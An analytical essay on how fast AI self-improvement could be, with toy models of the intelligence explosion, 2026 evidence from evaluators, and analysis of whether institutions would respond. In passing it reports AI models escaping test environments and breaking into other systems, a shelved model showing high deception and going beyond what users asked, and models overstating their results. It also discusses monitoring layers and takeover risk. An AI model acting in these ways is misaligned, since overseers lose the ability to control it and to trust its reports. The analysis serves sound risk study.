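Now suppose AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to S. Doubling S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing that research is also twice as productive as it was one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes

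2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r at 1.2 that is 0.89, so progress accelerates, and with r at 0.8 it is 1.19, so progress slows down. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and a fairly small disagreement about r leads to a disagreement about whether they take three years or twelve.

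With r at 1.2, the model's formula fits infinitely many doublings into the first 55 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached the limits of what the computers could do. Even if r is below 1, Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI automates AI research. He doesn't think we could handle that, even without further acceleration.

The first jump could be large because AI labor is growing much faster than human labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Companies have been increasing the computing power for running AI about 2.5 times a year and making models about ten times as efficient to run, which together allow 25 times as much AI work each year as the year before. This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but once AI's contribution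 rivals that of humans, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate.

### Estimates of r and the shortage of computing power

Nobody has measured r for AI that does all its own research, because no such AI exists. Researchers estimate it from how much human research has improved algorithms. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from such data that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, which in the model means r could be above 1.

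In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, uses a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and progress soon almost stops. At 3.6, each doubling takes about 60% as long as the last. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

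In one estimate from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a millionfold improvement could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its authors put little faith in the specific numbers. Their caution seems right, since the range for r includes both outcomes that optimists and pessimists argue about.

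The main objection to the model is that research takes a great deal of computing power as well as thinking, because AI researchers test ideas by training models. If the number of researchers doubles and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has half as many chips for experiments.

We can add a shortage of chips to the model by making the pace of research proportional to S^a instead of S, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 1, the shortage doesn't matter. If a is 0.5, doubling S makes research only 41% faster. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2 and a at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long, so progress slows down even though r is above 1. With r at 1.2, progress accelerates only if a is above 0.83, so someone who accepts the central estimate of r can still reject a fast takeoff.

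Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around both this objection and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. AI researchers might, for example, learn more from small experiments or improve an existing model instead of training another. Davidson now thinks the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strongest version of the objection, because the company sped up through extra AI labor while its computing power grew no faster than before. But he still finds it plausible that the shortage of computing power will slow progress later. Some algorithms may also show their advantages only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover those advantages without more chips.

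### The evidence from 2026

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI by its "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. This very fast growth is directly relevant to when advanced AI will arrive. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth. A doubling time that kept getting shorter because AI was doing more of the research would be evidence of an accelerating loop.

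METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how much its AI research had sped up. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

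Outsiders can't check most of the case for a doubling of the pace. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The public part relies heavily on a combined benchmark score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most useful for estimating *a*.

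Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

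A senior leader calls AI a major cause of the lab's progress, while the lab's safety report finds no significant acceleration. Both could be true if ordinary progress is getting harder, because AI might then contribute a great deal and only keep the overall pace from falling. Google and METR also studied different companies with different measures, so Anthropic may have sped up more. Still, with such different accounts from one lab, neither side has much evidence to rely on.

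The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario "AI 2027", treated METR's estimate as decisive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think AI will probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

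Several methods give similar dates. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, suggests the second half of 2027. So does extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated, while employees' reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. These methods aren't independent, though, since most start from evidence about one company. The forecasts have also moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Since one report can shift the forecasts this far, a conflicting report could shift them back.

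Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested more directly whether AI can make the discoveries that the loop requires. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as one humans had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so we can't tell how much they would have discovered without it.

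METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

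Much of the conflict disappears once we separate these kinds of work. AI is improving very quickly at research tasks whose results a computer can check, and this has probably sped up at least one leading company's work. There is much weaker evidence that AI can choose which problems are worth working on. If people still have to make those choices, their judgment limits the loop just as a shortage of chips would, and doubling S won't double the pace of research. The current evidence supports earlier arrival much better than it supports an r above 1 or an a near 1.

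### Whether organizations limit the speed

Kapoor and Narayanan earlier argued that organizations give AI important work only after it has proved itself. In November 2026, they made a related argument about speed in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. The three accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI's effects are felt.

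Electric power is the standard example of a technology whose benefits lagged its adoption. The first factory owners to replace a large steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic AI may likewise gain little until it changes who orders tests, who is liable for mistakes and how patients move through the building.

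Physical work is also hard to speed up. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but with smaller speedups in drug development and other fields with slow experiments than in mathematics or computer science.

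Some evidence suggests that adoption is speeding up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a pace of eightfold a year in 2026. Customers are buying AI faster than factory owners rebuilt for electricity. But a firm can pay for AI long before it reorganizes around it, so revenue probably overstates how much work has changed.

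The argument about organizations is convincing for the economy as a whole, but less so for the danger that worries pessimists most, because an AI developer doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories. It can use a new model for its own research the day training finishes. Takeoff could then happen inside one company while most of the economy still looked ordinary. To rule this out, an optimist has to argue either that AI research itself needs slow outside inputs, such as new chip factories, or that a very capable AI inside a company would have little power over the world until many organizations chose to rely on it. Evidence that hospitals adopt software slowly gives little support to either argument.

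### How speed affects risk once the cyber balance is fixed

Suppose a developer needs three months to find a serious flaw in its AI, correct it and check the correction. In the model, the developer has time for about 49 such rounds over the ten doublings if r is 0.8, and about 12 if r is 1.2. The difference is greatest at the end, when the AI is most capable. During the tenth doubling, the developer has time for nine rounds in the slow case and less than one in the fast case. Three months may be optimistic, since Anthropic took from January to August to find one of its own security incidents. At METR's current rate, AI time horizons roughly quadruple over a period that long.

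If AI improves faster, warnings also arrive later relative to the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, when those models were almost four months old. The delay did no known harm, but if capabilities were doubling every few weeks, a review with the same delay would describe models several generations out of date.

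People would also have less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the twentieth century happens ten times as fast and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate during the actual crisis, believed that the Americans would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks" if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. With less time available, governments' delays would also matter more.

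A fast takeoff would also enlarge the leading developer's advantage. If its nearest rival is four months behind and software quality doubles every six months, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good. If quality doubles every 2.1 months, the leader's software is almost four times as good. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a feedback loop in software alone from loops that also involve designing and manufacturing better chips. The software loop is the most likely to leave one company ahead, because it could run on computers the company already has. Making better chips requires suppliers, manufacturers and usually several countries, all of which would see what was happening and could bargain for a share.

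Settling the cyber balance has a mixed effect on this danger. If defenders win, rivals can't steal the leader's models, so its lead lasts longer and its AI faces weaker competition, whether or not the leader still controls it. If attackers win, theft narrows the lead but puts dangerous models in more hands. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, of an automated researcher trained in the near future, and they count this as a reason to slow down. A large enough lead would also leave defenders without AI of similar ability, so the conditions under which the cyber balance was settled would no longer hold. A win for defenders should therefore give pessimists little reassurance if they expect a fast takeoff, and more if they expect a slow one.

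### Whether alignment and defense would speed up too

Optimists can reply that a fast takeoff also speeds up safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company already has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it is working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and argues such a system could also do alignment research, secure critical infrastructure and help defend against dangerous AI agents. The recent machine-checked proofs for open-source software are an early example.

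If this is right, it is a mistake to judge a takeoff's danger by how many months it lasts. Suppose AI does most of the three-month repair and cuts it to three weeks. A developer then gets at least as many rounds of repair in the fast takeoff as in the slow one, so a short takeoff needn't be more dangerous than a long one.

The reply depends on alignment work speeding up as much as capability work, which it may not. Developers can test whether a model has become better at coding, but checking that it has no hidden goals is much harder, particularly if it can tell when it is being tested. AI has so far improved most at tasks whose answers can be checked. Developers would also have to trust the AI doing the alignment research. If it were subtly misaligned, it might produce convincing but useless safety methods, and the people reviewing them would work no faster than before. Defenses that need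 factories, clinical trials or public consent would lag for the same reasons as the rest of the economy.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems a fast takeoff creates, but that others would arrive before it did, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance. OpenAI itself says that the benefits of automated research don't always make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing.

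The counterargument is strongest if alignment turns out to be mostly careful engineering, because AI is already good at engineering with clear tests, and weakest if alignment requires judgment about things nobody knows how to test. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree on r, the shortage of chips and the date when AI automates research, and still disagree about whether a fast takeoff is dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues' pessimists disagreed with each other in much the same way about explosive economic growth.

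## Judging whether institutions would respond in time

Even if AI improves very quickly, someone could notice the danger and stop it. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how likely that is.

### Five steps that all have to succeed

For a response to work, somebody has to detect the danger, and the people in charge have to believe the warning. Someone among them must have the authority to act and must use it in time. Rivals must also not undo the response, for example by building the system that one company gave up.

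Suppose each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Institutions with a 90% chance of succeeding at each step would therefore still fail about 41% of the time. Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying stages supports the optimists here. A government that has detected a danger and believes in it will probably find the authority to act, so the later steps may deserve probabilities above 90%.

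Institutions that fail to respond successfully to one warning may also succeed after a later one. If they get three warnings, each with an independent 59% chance of a successful response, they have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance of each step | One warning | Three independent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 93% |
| 80% | 33% | 70% |
| 60% | 8% | 22% |

Someone who expects mediocre institutions to get three chances to respond should be more hopeful than someone who expects good institutions to get only one. The number of chances depends partly on takeoff speed and partly on whether the early failures are small enough to survive.

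Warnings are rarely independent, though. If no government has the legal power to halt a training run, the second warning will fail for the same reason as the first. If there is a 10% chance that nobody ever has that authority, and the other four steps are independent from one warning to the next, three warnings give an 86% chance of a timely response instead of 93%, and no number of warnings can raise it above 90%.

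If two teams each have a 90% chance of detecting a danger, and they miss things for unrelated reasons, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them detects it. Backing up this one step raises the overall chance only from 59% to 65%. Backing up all five steps in the same way would raise it to 95%.

### The ozone treaty

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies before. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. The treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans, was a more complete success.

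In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory for years. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply each spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors.

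Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, before research had firmly established that CFCs caused it. The first version required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, which would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer. But governments kept tightening the treaty, and those countries ended almost all production by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. When emissions of one banned gas began rising after 2012, scientists detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after they published their findings.

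All five steps succeeded, and governments acted without waiting for mass deaths. As with AI, only a few companies made the product, so there were few to persuade.

But CFCs were much easier to give up. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more refrigerants. Ozone loss was also slow. At the current rate measured by METR, the time horizons of AI models would double almost eight times in 28 months, the time between the discovery of the ozone hole and the treaty. AI training is also harder to monitor than CFCs, which anyone can detect by sampling the air, because nobody can tell from outside a data center what its computers are training.

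### The Soviet weapons program

Pessimists can point to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon afterward began a huge secret expansion of its biological weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of the scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty had no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

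In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the evidence was ambiguous enough that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to end the American biological weapons program, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Meselson and his colleagues then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

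Outsiders had a warning in this case, but they disagreed about what it meant, and those who were right had no way to stop the program. The program never caused a catastrophe, but that was because nobody used the weapons on a large scale, not because the treaty worked.

AI in 2026 falls somewhere between these two cases. Companies train their models in private, and people can reasonably disagree about what an incident shows, as they did about Sverdlovsk. But several companies have publicly disclosed embarrassing failures, which the Soviet government never did willingly.

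### OpenAI's pauses

Both sides can cite OpenAI's response to its own failures. In August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for the newest models the company planned to deploy. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the pause lasted two weeks and that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that.

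OpenAI's improvements after the Hugging Face break-in did not prevent its agents from escaping again in September, and the company paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training before resuming training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

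An optimist can fairly say that OpenAI, under heavy commercial pressure, stopped valuable work twice and gave up a major release, though no law required it to. The early failures also did limited harm, so the company got repeated chances, which make success more likely.

A pessimist can reply that the company acted only after its models had broken into other people's systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. If so, the company had detected the danger, but its executives didn't believe the warnings.

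Outsiders also have trouble judging what the pauses achieved. 刘 describes critics who asked what evidence people outside the company would have that the new safeguards worked. Some suspected that the pauses were marketing, or a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

Caution is also expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring, meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Investors were already complaining that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. But giving up one release had not stopped OpenAI from competing, since by December 1 AISI had published its tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

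### The White House Accord

Washington's main response was an agreement with the companies. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which appears as SpaceX in later statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI of all kinds. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

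1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including whether they hack into systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor to assess them.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee everyone else.

The layers resemble the backups in the five-step example, but the company pays for all of them, so it might weaken several at once if it were determined to go ahead. The accord also creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

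In October the task force that oversees the accord adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It plans a reporting system to warn the government early of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, but it did not discuss new rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That week its leaders warned companies not to delay notifying the government. Visa applications submitted by an Anthropic test model prompted the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

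The accord had no deadlines until December 3. By December 31, each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

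Moving from general promises to specific dates took just over two months, which is fast for a government. But hiring an auditor by December 31 will be weak evidence that anyone listens to auditors. A company delaying a profitable release because its auditor objected would be better evidence.

In June, Trump signed an order creating a program of advance reviews, which lets companies give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Taking part is voluntary, and the agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

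### Evaluators and people who quit

Outside evaluators have more access than they did a year ago. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it would host METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

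This should improve detection and make warnings easier to believe, because they will come from people who don't work for the company. But redactions can still keep much of the evidence from the public, as they did in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. The comparison with banks also leaves out the examiners' main advantage over METR. They work for regulators who can penalize a bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

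Employees can also give warnings, sometimes by resigning. Coxon, whose warning Hubinger backed, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

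Robinson's departure is hard to dismiss, because his job was to know how OpenAI handled safety. But two resignations don't show how most safety staff see their employers, since satisfied staff who stay seldom make the news. OpenAI's reply is also partly true, given its pauses.

Resignations attract attention, but they also remove the people best placed to notice the next problem. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety-minded staff should leave anyway. Whether that is good advice depends on which step in the institution's response is weakest. Staff give up little influence by leaving if they believe executives ignore their warnings, but a good deal if they can still get a launch delayed.

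### Congress after the midterms

A law could supply the authority that the accord lacks. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president repeated this on the day of the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the accord says laws might eventually make sense, so Trump could support one without abandoning the accord.

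Hearings are more likely, because Congress can hold them without the president. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A subpoena could force a company to hand over documents it would never volunteer, including any internal warnings that executives ignored, but it could not stop a training run.

A serious federal law would probably reassure pessimists more than optimists, because pessimists' estimates in the forecasting study depended more on American policy. But it would bind only companies subject to American law. Some campaigners therefore want an international agreement to slow AI. This is the aim of Team Human, a public movement described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

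### What secure computers would change

If cyber defense had the advantage over offense, a company could protect its most dangerous model from theft, but its executives would still have to decide whether to stop developing it. OpenAI's executives could have taken their staff's warnings seriously without better network security. Two governments with perfectly secure networks could still fail to agree on a limit, or agree on one and disagree about when to enforce it.

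Security would help governments more in checking an agreement they had already reached. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, and each put equipment in the other's data centers to report what the chips were doing. If attackers had the advantage, the host could falsify the reports, or the inspectors could use the equipment to steal secrets, so both governments would have good reason to refuse. Equipment that nobody could hack would weaken both objections.

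Strong cyber defenses would make it easier to check what a country had declared, but they would not reveal a data center that its government had kept secret. They would even make such a site harder to find, because governments often learn about cheating by spying. In the Soviet case, much of the best information came from a scientist who defected in 1989.

Secure weights would also protect a pause, since OpenAI would achieve much less by shelving a model if someone then stole it. In the five-step example, though, preventing theft strengthens only the last step. For a pessimist who gives every step 60%, raising that one to 90% increases the total only from 8% to 12%. Even that may be too generous, because a rival that can train its own model doesn't have to steal the shelved one.

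## Dividing the gap among the disagreements

Optimists and pessimists would still disagree about alignment, biology, takeoff speed and institutions if the cyber balance were settled. It is hard to work out how much of the gap between them each disagreement explains, because a catastrophe usually needs several things to go wrong, and how much a disagreement about one of them matters depends on what people believe about the others.

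### Estimates by cause of extinction

At one participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed both sides on what AI might have led to by 2100. Three of the outcomes were kinds of extinction: people using AI to kill everyone, a powerful AI doing it intentionally, and AI doing it without any person or machine intending it. "Powerful" meant better than humans at thinking in more than 95% of the areas that matter to the economy.

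| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median pessimist | Median optimist | Difference in points | Share of all three differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 11.98 | 78% |
| AI acting unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 2.99 | 19% |
| People misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.47 | 3% |

Human misuse covers every deliberate attack by people, whether with a pathogen, a new weapon or a computer network. If both sides agreed that the chance of extinction from misuse was zero, 97% of the difference would remain. The risk from terrorists and criminal hackers therefore accounts for very little of the disagreement about extinction, however much it matters for lesser disasters.

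Computer security could still matter to the other two causes. The survey's examples of unintended extinction included many pieces of critical infrastructure failing at once, and profit-seeking AI systems releasing enough carbon dioxide to make most of the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that killed everyone intentionally might have gained the means by hacking. Nobody asked the pessimists how much of their 12% involved hacking.

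The shares in the table are rough, because medians don't add up the way individual estimates do. If three pessimists each put the total risk at 9%, but one attributes all of it to intentional action by AI, one to an accident and one to misuse, the median for each cause is zero, although the median total is 9%. In the survey, the pessimists' medians for the three causes add up to 15.5%, while their median for existential catastrophe was 20%, partly because existential catastrophe also includes permanent collapse. Each median also depends on the answers of only one or two of the eleven people on each side.

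A cause of extinction is also not a single crux. When Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the participants' written arguments, most of the disagreement fell into four areas:

- whether AI would advance far enough by 2100
- how often it would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone
- whether killing everyone would remain very hard
- whether people would respond adequately

An optimist could reach 0.02% for intentional extinction through any of these, or by moderately doubting each. The cyber offense-defense balance is not on the list, though it could affect how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well people could respond.

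The survey shows that disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive explains little of the gap. The median pessimist gave a 12% chance that nobody would develop it by 2100, and the median optimist gave 10%. The pessimist gave a 4% chance that people would develop it but not use it widely, and the optimist gave 20%. That leaves roughly an 84% chance of widely used powerful AI for the pessimist and 70% for the optimist. Those figures differ by a factor of 1.2, while the estimates for intentional extinction differ by a factor of 800 before rounding. Nearly all of that disagreement must be about what happens once powerful AI is in use, including whether it becomes far more capable.

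### Six premises and two sets of answers

We need people on both sides to estimate the same steps to see which ones matter within one route. Carlsmith did this for his six-step argument about power-seeking AI and put the risk at about 5% by 2070. In 2023 a group of superforecasters reviewed the argument and estimated the same six steps.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Share of the gap |
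|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts at a high level | 65% | 80% | 0.8 | −6% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 0.9 | −4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 58% | 0.7 | −12% |
| Misaligned systems do over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 65% |
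| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. For the permanent loss of control, the share is

log(40/5) ÷ log(5.1376/0.2088) = 0.903 ÷ 1.391 = 65%

A negative share means that the superforecasters gave the higher figure, so their answer to that premise makes the gap smaller.

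The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Multiplied together, their answers give a 42% chance of a world in which people have the means and the motive to build such AI and find aligned versions much harder to build, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's answers. But Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in such a world at about 25%, while the superforecasters' figures imply 0.5%.

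The superforecasters thought alignment would probably be hard but expected people to limit the damage, so in this comparison the difficulty of alignment doesn't explain why they were less worried. Field's survey suggested the same.

The table's rows don't separate takeoff speed from institutional reliability. Carlsmith gives three main reasons why misaligned systems might never do a trillion dollars of damage. He expects earlier, smaller failures to serve as warnings. The systems may also have limited abilities or short-term goals, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. He thinks damage on that scale is less likely to grow into a permanent loss of control if takeoff is slow, and that the world might "get its act together" by then. Both premises therefore depend on takeoff speed and institutional reliability, and we can't tell from the table how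 much of the 65% is due to either.

People's estimates for later premises also depend on how generously they interpret the earlier ones. Suppose a superforecaster counts moderate difficulty as "much harder", and Carlsmith counts only severe difficulty. The superforecaster will give the alignment premise a higher probability and serious damage a lower one, because the cases he is considering include many mild ones. Some of their apparent disagreement about damage would then be a disagreement about alignment. Definitions visibly affected estimates elsewhere in the same exercise. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance to the first premise, which requires AI to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, but a 40% chance to artificial general intelligence by the same year.

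Multiplying group estimates is as unreliable as adding medians. The superforecasters' estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate of the probability that all six were true was 1%. Measured by the overall estimates, the gap is a factor of five instead of 25. The shares in the table describe the larger gap, so they are better evidence about which premises matter than about how much each one matters.

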